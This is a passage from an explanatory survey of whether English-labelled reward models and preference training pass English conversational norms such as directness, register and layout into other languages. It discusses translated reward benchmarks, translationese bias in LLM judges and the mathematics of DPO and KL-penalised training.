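Reasoning, which covers mathematics and programming, accounts for much of the advantage. Without reasoning, the English-trained models would have scored lower in Chinese, by 2.8 and 1.8 points. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model agreed with the label 54.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

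No Chinese speaker labelled any of the pairs used for the Chinese chat result. Both kinds of reward model learned from the same English judgements, and the test used English judgements too, so the result isn't evidence of different Chinese norms. Training on Chinese text may simply have helped the model to follow Chinese conversation, or to recognise the wording of translated Chinese.

Hong and colleagues attribute the general advantage of English to how little English training disturbs the underlying model. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and took the vector that represented each version in its last layer. They stacked the five vectors in a matrix and calculated the share of its largest singular value:

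share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

A share near 1 means the five vectors point in almost the same direction, so the model hardly distinguishes the languages. English training kept the share closest to its original value, while Korean training tended to raise it most. English training may therefore preserve more of the model's information about Korean, perhaps including the difference between polite and plain endings. However, English labels can't teach the model which ending to reward.

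*M-RewardBench* extended the comparison to 23 languages by running RewardBench through Google Translate and removing items that depended on English spelling or grammar. It tested 25 reward models, including language models acting as judges, and all of them scored lower on the translated items than in English. The LLM judges lost 3 points on average, while the models trained on preference pairs lost more than 8.

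Half of the 2,869 items in each language test reasoning, where the ten best models lost only about 2 points on average. In chat they lost about 6 on average, but the seven LLM judges among them lost between 0.6 and 2.8 points, while the three models trained on preference pairs lost between 10 and 21.

The gap has since narrowed for the best systems. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.1 across the 23 languages and 88.8 in English. Current models can evidently apply English labels to translated text almost as well as to the original.

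### English labels in the test set

A translated benchmark treats the English annotators' choice as the right answer in every language. Suppose a Japanese test contains 100 translated pairs. In 90 of them, one response has a factual error. In the other ten, the responses differ only in manner, and English annotators chose the direct one while most Japanese readers would choose the softened one. If two reward models both spot every error, the one that applies English norms would score 100 and the one that applies Japanese norms would score 90. The scores would be reversed if Japanese readers chose the right answers, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would choose the wrong model for Japanese users.

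How much this harms the benchmark depends on how often preferences reverse between English and Japanese. If they reversed in one of 100 pairs, the benchmark would still be a good guide to general quality. But we can't tell from its scores how many pairs reverse, because it has no Japanese labels to compare with the English ones.

High scores on translated tests are weak evidence against the critics and may support part of their case. They show that a reward model applies what it learned in English to other languages, at least for the mix of qualities the benchmark measures. They do not show whether preferences about directness or layout transfer along with the preference for accuracy.

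Low scores are just as hard to interpret. A reward model that loses 20 points in chat matches English annotators' preferences less often, but this may be because it handles the language poorly rather than because it has learned other norms. Translation quality also affects scores. Scores on M-RewardBench rose by 1 to 3 points when Google Translate replaced a weaker translation system.

The same problem affects measures of consistency. *M-RewardBench* uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to compare each model's choices in English with its choices in other languages, and treats higher agreement as greater robustness. That makes sense for a mathematical proof, whose correctness doesn't depend on the language. But a reward model that chose the direct response to the draft letter in English and the softened one in Japanese might be right both times, and this measure would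 count it as inconsistent. Most of the disagreements were in chat, where prompts less often have an objectively correct answer.

To check whether the English labels still applied after translation, the developers showed native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish samples of translated pairs in random order and asked which response in each pair they preferred.

| Language | Agreement with the labels at first (%) | After revision (%) |
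|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1 | 94.2 |
| Indonesian | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| Spanish | 80.0 | 98.0 |

Spanish speakers initially disagreed with one label in five. The developers attributed most disagreements to annotation errors, such as choosing a helpful but harmful answer where the item was meant to test refusal. They filtered the translations, discussed cases with the annotators and updated labels to match the purpose of each part of the test. This is reasonable for a safety benchmark, but the later figures no longer measure independent agreement. The developers could also have mistaken a real difference in preference for an error.

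The initial disagreement is not evidence of different norms either, because the developers did not ask a comparable group of English speakers to repeat the exercise. People who share a language also often disagree. Wu and colleagues cite earlier dialogue studies in which human judges agreed with each other only 63 and 66 per cent of the time.

In a separate check, members of the M-RewardBench team who were native or expert speakers of Indonesian or Spanish judged 50 randomly chosen items. The paper gives examples of disagreement but no overall rate. Its three Indonesian examples are questions about how to "destroy" an opponent at chess, what happens if someone deliberately takes many sleeping pills, and how to prepare herbal remedies for anxiety. In each, one response answers the question and the other refuses. The examples therefore concern what an assistant should be willing to do, not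 how politely it should refuse.

Multilingual tests often rely on translation. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets, counting each dataset once for every language it covers. Of these instances, 56 per cent were translated from English, 36 per cent were originally written in the language, and 8 per cent were partly adapted. Datasets for Europe and East Asia relied most on translation, which matters for German, Japanese and Korean.

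The audit covers many kinds of tests, from translation to mathematics, so its percentages may not hold for reward benchmarks. A test written natively in a language also does not necessarily measure that language's norms. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that a factual quiz based on Wikipedia can be native and still culturally shallow. Only eight of the 51 benchmarks reported annotator characteristics such as geographic origin or education, so readers often cannot tell whose preferences the labels represent.

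### Learning a translator's style

Yang found that translated tests can also mislead when the same translator produced the reward model's training data. Preferred Networks made three Japanese versions of RewardBench-2, one each with Gemma 4, Qwen3 and its own translation model. It then trained three reward models, each on English pairs mixed with one translator's Japanese versions of them. Each reward model scored highest on the test translated by the same model as its training data. The one trained on Gemma's translations scored 85.5 on Gemma's test and 72.1 on the test translated by the company's own model.

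Yang compares this to LLM judges' known tendency to favour text in their own style. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same translator wrote both responses in every test pair. A simple bonus for Gemma's style would cancel out, just as the effect of *Sie* does when both responses contain it. The model must have learned how the translator's wording differs between better and worse responses, or it may read familiar wording more accurately.

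The first possibility matters more for conversational norms. For example, a translator that made rejected responses slightly less formal would give the reward model a clue that worked only on that translator's test. Part of the 13-point gap may exist because one translation could be harder to judge than another, but that would not explain why the other reward models did best on different tests. A reward model's accuracy in Japanese evidently depends a good deal on wording that no annotator judged.

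Yang averages the results of the three tests so that no reward model benefits from matching a single translator. The average measures general quality more fairly, but all three versions keep the same English labels, so a reward model that applied English norms to Japanese would still have the advantage.

Training on translated Japanese alone did no better on this average than training on the original English, and it lowered English accuracy from 81.0 to 73.4. Training on both improved the Japanese score and preserved almost all of the English accuracy. A final model with 31 billion parameters scored 82.9 in Japanese, matching a reference model more than twice its size. The best of the other open models tested scored 77.9.

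The finding about translated training data agrees with earlier work. Hong and colleagues' English-trained models did better on average than those trained on translations. Wu and colleagues found average win rates of 58.8 per cent for direct transfer and 57.5 per cent for translated training data across 30 language pairs. All of these comparisons concern the language of the text, not whose preferences it contains.

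Mixing the languages may strengthen English norms. Every pair in Yang's mixed data appears in English and Japanese with the same label, so the reward model learns to prefer the same response in both languages. This is useful when one response contains a factual error. With the draft letter, it would train the model to reward directness as much in Japanese as in English. This is an inference, since Yang measured accuracy, not tone. If the effect exists, a benchmark with English labels would count it as an improvement.

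### Judges that prefer translated text

An LLM judge needs no preference pairs in the target language, but it can favour wording that native speakers find unnatural. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a series of questions, each with a human-written answer and a version of it that a machine had translated out of the language and back. They tested 30 languages, with 200 questions in each, and showed every pair in both orders. Their measure of bias ignores cases where the judge changed its mind when the order changed:

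bias = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

If the judge was consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and chose the machine version in 40 of those 160, the bias would be 0.25. GPT-4o showed little bias in languages with plenty of digital text, but a lot of bias in languages without much. *M-RewardBench* uses the same classification of languages and puts German and Japanese in the top class, so the bias is probably small for them.

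Zhang and colleagues found that the judge chose the machine version more often when that version's internal representation in a language model was closer to English, and also when its words were easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't trace the bias to particular training data. Still, the correlations suggest how English could influence a judge even if nobody had labelled any preference pairs in English.

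This is evidence about fluency, because translating an answer into another language and back mostly changes its wording. It could also change how polite the answer is, but the experiment did not measure that.

To reduce the bias, Zhang and colleagues developed DIBJudge, a training method that separates features useful for judging from those that mark a text as translated. It lowered the bias by an average of 56 to 80 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. The larger of two DIBJudge models scored 91.4 on M-RewardBench, the highest in the comparison. DIBJudge might still apply English norms, however, because a judge that prefers natural Japanese can also prefer answers that open with a blunt verdict.

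*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) found a similar weakness in language models that had not been trained as judges. The researchers collected 600 English subtitle lines that an older machine translation system had translated into unnatural Swedish, and a native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version of each translation. They calculated the probability that 16 fairly small language models assigned to each version, using the average log-probability per word or word piece so that longer sentences were not at a disadvantage.

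Without the English source, the models assigned the human version a higher probability than the older system's in only 46 to 58 per cent of cases. When the prompt asked for a translation and included the English line, but none of the preceding dialogue, the range fell to 32 to 49 per cent. Including the English apparently made literal wording more probable. The human version did worse against GPT-5's translations, at 40 to 47 per cent without the source, but this is less clearly a fault, because an annotator considered GPT-5's version as good as the human one in about 40 per cent of cases and better in another 6 per cent.

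These figures do not show which sentences a reward model would score higher, because they measure how likely a sentence is, not how good it is. The researchers also deliberately selected lines that the older system had translated badly. But a reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model, so it may start with a similar bias towards translated wording. Preference training could then weaken that bias, or leave it in place if the training pairs were themselves translations.

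### Conduct in other cultures

Some newer tests do use labels based on local norms, but they mostly concern what people should do. *CRISP*, which covers 19 cultures, used language models to turn about 1,600 norms from existing collections into everyday scenarios that require a decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the relevant norm, scored each proposed decision from 1 to 5. Its scores matched those of human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other.

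The developers then had reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each scenario. The table shows the average quality of the chosen answers on NormCompass, which is CRISP's own test, and on CultureForest, a separate test with a different scale.

| Method of choosing | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| Seven general reward models | 3.60 to 3.83 | 54.45 to 56.23 |
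| CRISP reward model, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.23 |

All seven general reward models did worse than random choice on CultureForest, so a high score on ordinary preference tests evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about local customs. CRISP's advantage on NormCompass is less convincing because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both CRISP's training labels and the test scores. This is less of a problem for CultureForest, which has its own scoring procedure.

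These results do not show how reward models judge other languages. The published prompts for generating scenarios are in English and include no instruction to write in the local language, so the test appears to consist of English text about other cultures. A reward model could correctly judge an English scenario about when a German colleague is expected to open a present and still misjudge the choice between *du* and *Sie* in German text.

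One part of CRISP's evaluation is designed to exclude differences in manner. For each scenario in a set, the developers prepared an appropriate answer, a generic one that left out the decisive action, and one that recommended the opposite, all meant to be similar in fluency, style and length. In one scenario, a German employee receives a farewell present at work, where the norm is to open it straight away. The appropriate answer recommends opening it in front of the group, and the opposite answer recommends thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. CRISP's reward model chose the appropriate answer. General reward models chose the opposite one, and because both answers are polite, their mistake concerns conduct rather than manner.

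Think-as-Locals (2025) is a reward model that writes out its judgement, developed alongside the ten-culture benchmark mentioned in the first section. Only the linguistics part of that benchmark seems likely to involve manner, while the rest concerns facts or conduct. Zhang and colleagues report that Think-as-Locals scored 84.5 on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6 for mR3, a multilingual reward model of similar size. The lower score does not mean that it has worse cultural judgement, because a test with English labels counts every departure from them as a mistake, even one made for good cultural reasons.

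### Testing manner alone

None of these tests varies only directness or register, but the Swedish dataset contains some suitable material. For "Why don't you go get some sleep?", said out of concern, the older translation system produced *Gå och lägg dig* ("Go to bed"), which reads like an order. The annotator's version was *Ska inte du gå och försöka sova lite?* ("Shouldn't you go and try to sleep a little?"). Other pairs differ in formality. The system used *gåva* for a gift in a casual scene where *present* would be natural. It also used the everyday verb *pratar* for police discussing a murder, where the more formal *talar* was a better fit.

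Kunz and colleagues describe the problem in each pair, so a researcher could select the pairs where the problem is tone and have reward models score them. The published results don't report these pairs separately, because the categories they fall under, unnatural word choice and subtle changes of meaning, include many other faults. The pairs are also single lines of film dialogue, so this would be only a first step towards testing a chatbot's answers.

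A more direct test could use the draft letter. Native Japanese speakers would write a direct and a softened response in Japanese, naming the same faults in the same order and at about the same length. English speakers would do the same in English. Writing all the responses from scratch would avoid the effects of a translator's style. Other native Japanese speakers would check that both Japanese responses sounded natural, since a reward model might otherwise score one higher for its fluency.

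The English-trained reward model would then score all four responses, and Japanese readers would choose between the two Japanese ones. Converted to log-odds, as in the earlier examples, their choices are on the same scale as the scores. A hypothetical result might look like this:

| Comparison | Direct minus softened |
|---|---|
| Reward model, English responses | +0.41 |
| Reward model, Japanese responses | +0.38 |
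| Japanese readers, 30 per cent choosing direct | −0.85 |

Here the reward model would have carried its English preference into Japanese almost unchanged, and most Japanese readers would disagree with it. If 55 per cent of readers chose the direct response, the equivalent difference would be +0.20, so the reward model would match the majority's preference but overstate its strength. If the model's difference in Japanese were close to zero, the preference for directness would not have transferred, even if the model still detected factual errors in both languages. The test would need many letters and other requests, because the result for a single pair could reflect an odd choice of words.

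To test register, a researcher could have the reward model score the same German answer with *du* and with *Sie*, and change only the description of the situation. The model's choices could then be compared with those of German speakers. If it preferred *Sie* for a bank's assistant and *du* for a games company's, it would be responding to the situation. If the test included only bank customers, a model that always preferred *Sie* might also look correct.

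## Does reward training pass these norms on to the model?

Reward training can make a model's existing habits much more common. It could therefore spread an English preference for blunt verdicts or bullet points through a model's Japanese or German answers, but nobody has shown that it does. Researchers have measured how preference training changes fluency, general quality, opinions and refusals in other languages, but these studies did not measure directness, register or structure.

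### What a reward can change

The first section gave the optimum for reward training with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model. If π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of a response y under the policy and the frozen copy, the best possible policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the penalised average that training maximises turns that average into

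β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better than π*.

For a choice between two styles, the formula can be written in terms of odds:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(reward difference / β)

Suppose a model opens with its verdict in 30 per cent of its Japanese answers about draft letters, and these direct answers receive 1 point more reward than softened ones. The starting odds of a direct answer are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. With β at 0.5, training multiplies these odds by e² = 7.39, which raises them to 3.17 and the share of direct answers to 76 per cent. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting share.

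| Direct answers before training (%) | After training, β = 1 (%) | After training, β = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54 | 76 |
| 5 | 13 | 28 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In on-policy training, the model learns only from responses it generates itself, so a high reward for a style has no effect unless the model produces that style. If one Japanese answer in 1,000 contains an apology that Japanese readers would expect, a group of eight answers will include at least one such apology less than 1 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 about 6 per cent of the time. Training would therefore rarely reinforce the apology, even if the reward model scored it highly.

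Chat models already produce many verdicts and bullets, so an English-trained reward model could make them dominant in Japanese even if the policy never trains on an English or translated sentence.

### Training on translated responses

DPO on translated pairs works differently, because the policy trains on the translated text itself. Its loss for each pair is

−log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

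DPO's loss applies even to responses that the model would almost never write, so it can teach the model new wording. Guo and colleagues used this to train models towards native Chinese text, but DPO can also teach a model a translator's phrasing in the same way.

Structure may pass to the model more easily than translationese. If an awkward phrase appears in both responses, training raises its probability in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two effects partly cancel. If bullets appear only in the chosen response, no opposing effect offsets the increase in their probability. This is an inference from the loss formula, and it holds only when developers use that loss on its own.

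Lee and colleagues, for example, added a second term that directly raises the probability of the translated chosen response. With this term, a Korean model learns to imitate everything in that response, including the translator's speech level and the English order of the answer. The researchers report that their method made desirable responses more probable, so the translated data did change the policy. But their measurement does not separate the effects of content, wording and layout.

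Safety training gives a clearer example of English manner entering through the text. *MPO* (2025) describes a method for training models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. Each preference pair combines the model's refusal of an English request with a dispreferred response from an existing dataset, both translated with Google Translate, so every chosen response is a translated English refusal. If the other response complies with the request, the label teaches the model to refuse but not how politely to do so. No pair contrasts a blunt refusal with a gentle one, so the manner of refusing comes entirely from the English original.

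The developers' data is on-policy only in English. They describe it as on-policy because the model wrote the refusals itself, but the model might have refused quite differently if they had asked it in Japanese.

### Fluent Norwegian from a disfluent judge

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what a reward passes on to a model. It tests whether on-policy training can keep a model's Norwegian natural even when the judge supplying the reward writes poor Norwegian. Norwegian suited this test because developers have pretrained several models on it, but nobody has published a set of hand-written example answers.

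The researchers compared three models derived from Mistral Nemo 12B. For the on-policy model, they took NorMistral 11B, which had extra pretraining on Norwegian, and used 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer questions. The model then wrote eight responses to each machine-translated prompt, and an LLM judge scored every response from 1 to 10. The second model started from the same checkpoint but learned by imitating machine translations of human-written English answers to the same prompts. The third was the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, which also served as the judge.

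Five native speakers, all master's students, compared the three models' answers to 100 Norwegian prompts in 300 pairs. Each rater spent 15 to 20 hours on the task. A model earned a full point when more raters preferred its answer and half a point for a tie.

The on-policy model won 67.5 per cent of the points against the model trained on translations and 91.8 per cent against Mistral Nemo. The translation-trained model won 87.5 per cent against Mistral Nemo. About a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models were ties, so the on-policy model won roughly 51 of the 100 pairs outright and lost 16. Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional translationese. After one round of training on translations, for instance, the model began a description of Eurovision with *Basert på opprinnelsen* ("Based on its origin"), an opening more common in English.

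The on-policy model therefore wrote far better Norwegian than its own judge. To check whether this was peculiar to Mistral Nemo, the researchers repeated the training with other judges, eight in all, and measured fluency with an automatic scorer. The scorer agreed with the raters' consensus in 85.5 per cent of the pairs where they had a preference. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, while the fluency of the models they trained stayed between 92.1 and 94.2. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.067). Eight judges are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the narrow range of the trained models' scores also indicates that the judge's fluency had little effect on theirs.

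A small amount of translated text measurably reduced the model's fluency. When the researchers translated the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian before the first stage, the final model's fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0. English examples did less harm, presumably because they could not teach the model bad Norwegian.

#### What the judge could still pass on

These results show that a judge does not necessarily pass its own translationese on to the model, but not whether it passes on English norms. Raters were instructed to consider only the quality of the language and to ignore length, creativity and, in most cases, formatting, so they would not have penalized a fluent Norwegian answer for having an English structure.

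The judge could easily have rewarded English habits. For each prompt, it received the human-written English answer as a reference, with a warning that this was not the only good approach. Besides accuracy, it had to assess whether the tone was suitably casual, polite and friendly, whether the answer used paragraphs and markdown well, and whether its length suited the question.

One of the worked examples in those instructions shows how an English habit could pass to the model. A user thanks the assistant for a carbonara recipe and asks two more questions. The English reference begins "Great questions!", and the Norwegian answer begins with the same compliment, *Flotte spørsmål!* It also follows the reference's layout closely, with the same two bold headings and a list of substitutes. The answer gets 9 out of 10. Norwegian readers may well like it, but nobody asked them, and one group of readers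 might find praise for a question warm while another finds it insincere.

The training algorithm could also strengthen a mild preference of this kind. For each prompt, it subtracts the average score of the eight responses from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the eight are equally accurate, but four open with a compliment and score 8, while the other four score 7. After rescaling, the two groups are as far apart as if four accurate responses had scored 9 and four inaccurate ones 3. A one-point preference can therefore influence the policy as strongly as a serious error would when the responses differ only in manner.

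Samuel and colleagues saw a reward quickly change a habit the model already had. After the English conversations, the model sometimes answered short Norwegian prompts in English. The judge's instructions capped such answers at 2 out of 10, and within 50 training steps the model always answered in Norwegian. The optimum formula describes this case, since the model could already answer in either language and the reward favoured one. A preference about tone would normally be weaker but would work the same way.

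The researchers have published their 300 annotated pairs, so other Norwegian speakers could rate the same answers for tone and structure. This alone would not separate the judge's effect from that of the 1,000 English conversations.

### Preference training in many languages

Researchers have mostly tested whether multilingual preference training makes models better overall. *Okapi* (2023) introduced ranked responses in 26 languages and reported that reinforcement learning on them worked better than only training models to imitate example answers. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, describe Okapi's preference data as translated from English. They point out that newer models without preference training, including Aya 23 8B, outperformed Okapi's, and suggest translation artefacts as a possible reason. The newer models also had better pretraining, so the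 comparison is weak evidence against using translated preferences.

Dang and colleagues built their own preference pairs to steer a model away from translationese. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages and collected two responses to each. One was a machine translation of an English answer from Cohere's Command model. Command R+, a stronger multilingual model, wrote the other directly in the target language. A reward model ranked the translated response lower 91 per cent of the time.

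The preference label in these pairs thus mostly marked which response had not been translated, as the researchers intended. That should help fluency, but the losing response differed in several ways at once. It came from a weaker multilingual model, had been through a translator, and kept the structure of an English answer. A policy trained on such pairs might learn to avoid English structure as well as translationese, if Command R+ organised its Japanese or Turkish answers differently. If both models used the same verdicts and bullets, the pairs would contain no evidence about structure.

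In languages absent from the preference data, a version of Aya 23 8B trained on English pairs alone won 46.3 per cent of comparisons with the original model, and one trained on five languages won up to 54.9 per cent. Ties counted for neither side, so a model could win less than half the time and still win more often than it lost. Some benefit from the English training evidently carried over to these languages, and training on more languages increased it.

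Training on the model's own responses also did better than DPO on the fixed pairs, with the largest gap being 54.4 to 43.8 per cent. This on-policy training used a weak penalty (β = 0.01). At the exact optimum, a style that starts at 30 per cent and whose reward is 0.05 points higher would reach 98 per cent. Real training stops well before the optimum, so with a penalty this weak, the amount of training matters more than β.

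#### Reading a reward out of an English model

Some newer methods dispense with both translated responses and a separate reward model. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, started with a Llama 3 model that had already gone through DPO on English data. Rearranging the optimum formula gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

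up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. Any text that English preference training made more likely therefore counts as preferred. The researchers had the model write ten responses to each prompt in Spanish, Russian, German and French, scored them with this formula and a penalty for length, and used the best and worst as a new preference pair.

Each response was scored as an answer to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply in the response's language, such as German. In a check on 100 pairs per language, this method agreed with GPT-4o on 61 to 69 per cent of non-English pairs. Scoring against the prompt in the original language gave 54 to 57 per cent agreement. Translating the responses into English and scoring those gave 46 to 48 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

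The English prompt improves agreement but removes information about register. A German user who writes *du* may expect *du* in return, but the English prompt contains only "you". The reward therefore can't depend on which pronoun the user chose, though it may still favor *du* or *Sie* overall. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

After two rounds of preference training, the average win rate on a multilingual chat test rose by 12.72 points, but by only 5.97 after correcting for length. This suggests that part of the improvement came from longer answers, despite the length penalty. Because length is part of response structure, the result is a rare hint that preference training can change structure in other languages. It does not show that English speakers' preference for longer answers caused the change, or that German and Russian readers would have objected to it.

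#### Ranking the model's own answers

In CroCo, Zhang and colleagues used an English-trained reward model to choose preference pairs from the responses of the model being trained. They tested this on EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. Training the models to imitate translated answers lowered scores on a set of language and knowledge tests in nearly every case, by up to 11.3 points. DPO on the models' own responses never lowered scores by more than 1.3 points and usually raised them slightly.

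Training EuroLLM on the Aya model's responses instead of its own made the gains smaller and less consistent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using the model's own responses matters more than the quality of the responses. The most successful approach therefore works only with conversational styles the model already produces. CroCo could make a rare style more frequent if the reward model scored it highly, but it has no outside source of Japanese or German conversational norms.

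Zhang and colleagues also tried generating fresh responses throughout training, only in Danish, and this worked less well than training on pairs fixed at the start. They argue that a policy that keeps adjusting to a reward model amplifies that model's biases. Dang and colleagues found that fresh responses worked better, but they compared them with pairs written by other models. Neither group measured a stylistic bias, so Zhang and colleagues' explanation is still a conjecture. If it is right, developers who generate responses throughout training have more reason to worry about English preferences in their reward model.

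#### Who judged the results

A language model judged the open-ended answers in all of this recent work, as the table shows.

| Study | Responses used in training | Source of the ranking | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Fixed pairs, or the policy's own | Cohere's reward model | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Yang and colleagues | The policy's own | An English DPO model | GPT-4o |
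| Zhang and colleagues | The policy's own | A reward model trained on English preferences | Qwen3.6-35B and Magistral Small |
| Lee and colleagues | Translations by gpt-5-chat and English originals | English labels | gpt-5-chat |

*mR3* (2025), a project on multilingual reward models, likewise used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the policies it trained. If training made a model's German answers blunter and the judge favored blunt answers, the win rate would rise. Improvements on these tests are compatible with the critics' claim, but also with no change in tone.

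Lee and colleagues' results may also be biased because gpt-5-chat both translated the training responses and judged the trained models. A model that had picked up gpt-5-chat's Korean style might have scored higher for that reason. All the methods they compared used the same translations, so this bias would affect the size of the improvement over the starting model more than the ranking of the methods.

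The result can depend on the judge. In Danish, Qwen rated the CroCo-trained Aya model above the original in 61.0 per cent of comparisons, but Magistral did so in 49.3 per cent. Magistral is less accurate than Qwen on M-RewardBench, so it may have made more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did no human evaluation, which might have shown which judge agreed more closely with Danish readers.

### Before and after preference training

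Comparing the same model before and after preference training comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) makes this comparison for nine checkpoints from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. These models are old, but few later studies have separated the training stages as carefully.

In one test, a model had to guess a secret word from a conversation in which one person gave hints about it. Before any chat training, accuracy was about the same for American, Indian and Nigerian English. Training Mistral to imitate example answers raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference training afterwards changed accuracy much less. Most of the gap appeared before preference training, but someone who tested only the finished model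 could easily have attributed it to the reward.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Chat training raised Llama 2's agreement with Americans relative to its agreement with people in some other countries. The model agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians before training and 4.5 points more afterwards. It agreed with Americans 2.5 points less than with Nigerians before training and 3.5 points more afterwards. Meta never released the intermediate checkpoint from just before reward training, so we can't tell how much of this change the reward caused. The survey also measured opinions rather than conversational norms, and a model can state an American opinion in any tone.

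#### A preference that did not pass on

In their most useful finding for the critics' claim, the reward model had a clear American bias that the policy did not acquire. The researchers collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and scored answers naming 181 countries with the reward model used to train Starling, a chat model based on Mistral. For the countries that the polling company Gallup also asks about, the reward model's ranking closely matched Americans' ranking, with a correlation of 0.85 for the 2023 poll and 0.93 for the 2017 poll.

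Starling ranked countries much as the untrained Mistral model did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's. A bias in the reward model evidently does not always carry over to the model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during preference training, so the reward had little chance to affect Starling's answers to them.

They measured the two models somewhat differently. For the policy, they ranked countries by how predictable each completed answer was, which depends partly on how often a country's name appears in ordinary text. Preference training could have changed what Starling would say in conversation without changing this measure much.

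If their explanation is correct, it applies less well to manner. Few prompts concern flags, but every response has a length, a layout and some degree of directness, so the reward affects these throughout training. Training should therefore be more likely to pass on a preference for bullet points than a preference for Canada. Consistent with this, Ryan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models' outputs longer and more assertive.

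The language of the prompts may matter in the same way. Using an English-trained reward model on Japanese prompts can change the policy's Japanese directly throughout training. If all preference training is in English, the policy's Japanese changes only if the new habit transfers across languages. Dang and colleagues' results show that general quality does transfer from English, but they don't show whether bluntness does.

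#### More refusals, little change in accuracy

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) suggests that late training can change what a model will write more than what it has learned. The study tested 26 models on survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, with particular attention to 29 questions on topics that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance.

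The researchers could follow one model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, through three stages. The table shows how often it refused the sensitive questions at each stage and how accurate it was when it answered, where 1 means an exact match with the average survey response.

| Stage | Refusal rate (%) | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 35.7 | 0.667 |

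Refusals doubled with DPO and nearly doubled again in the final stage, while accuracy rose slightly and then levelled off. The final stage rewards answers that a program can verify, so preference labels cannot be the only cause of the increase.

Zahraei and colleagues also examined the probabilities that models gave to the possible survey responses when they refused to answer, and compared these with real survey data. Across models, the suppressed answers were slightly more accurate than the answers the models did give (0.718 against 0.690). When the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusal, the models gave the suppressed answers. The researchers call this effect an alignment veto.

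The study concerns cultural values and counts refusals without examining how politely the models phrased them, so it is relevant to conversational norms only by analogy. If preference training made a model blunt in Japanese, the model might still be able to write softened answers, and an instruction in the prompt might be enough to bring them back. The optimum formula also suggests this, because under it training makes a style rarer without removing it. In the example with β at 0.5, softened answers fall from 70 to 24 per cent.

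### Measuring tone after training

None of these studies compares the directness, register or structure of a model's responses before and after training on translated preference data. A researcher could test this directly without much difficulty by taking a model trained on example answers but not on preferences, translating a set of English preference pairs into German, and training two copies of the model on them with DPO. One copy would get the original labels, and the other would get labels reversed wherever the two responses were equally accurate and differed only in manner.

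Both copies would see the same translated text, so a difference between them could not come from translationese or from the starting model. The researcher would then ask each copy for feedback on 200 new German letters and count how many answers opened with a verdict, used bullets or ended with an offer of help. That many letters would be just enough to detect a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of answers with one of these features. If the copies gave equally direct answers, the labels would have had little effect on directness, regardless of how a reward model trained on those labels might score direct answers.

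To test on-policy training as well, the researcher could train one reward model on each set of labels and use each model to score a policy's own German responses during training. If the policy shifted towards verdicts with the original labels but not with the altered ones, that would show that a reward can pass on a habit without supplying any text to imitate. The researcher would still need to ask German readers whether they minded the habit.

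## Does annotation by native speakers give better results?

Preference labels from native speakers have improved models' answers to questions about local culture. The experiments did not measure tone, so they don't show whether such labels would also correct an answer that is too blunt or in the wrong register. Native speakers' labels also depend on the instructions they follow and the responses they choose between, and developers often take both from work in English.

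### Judgements about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture

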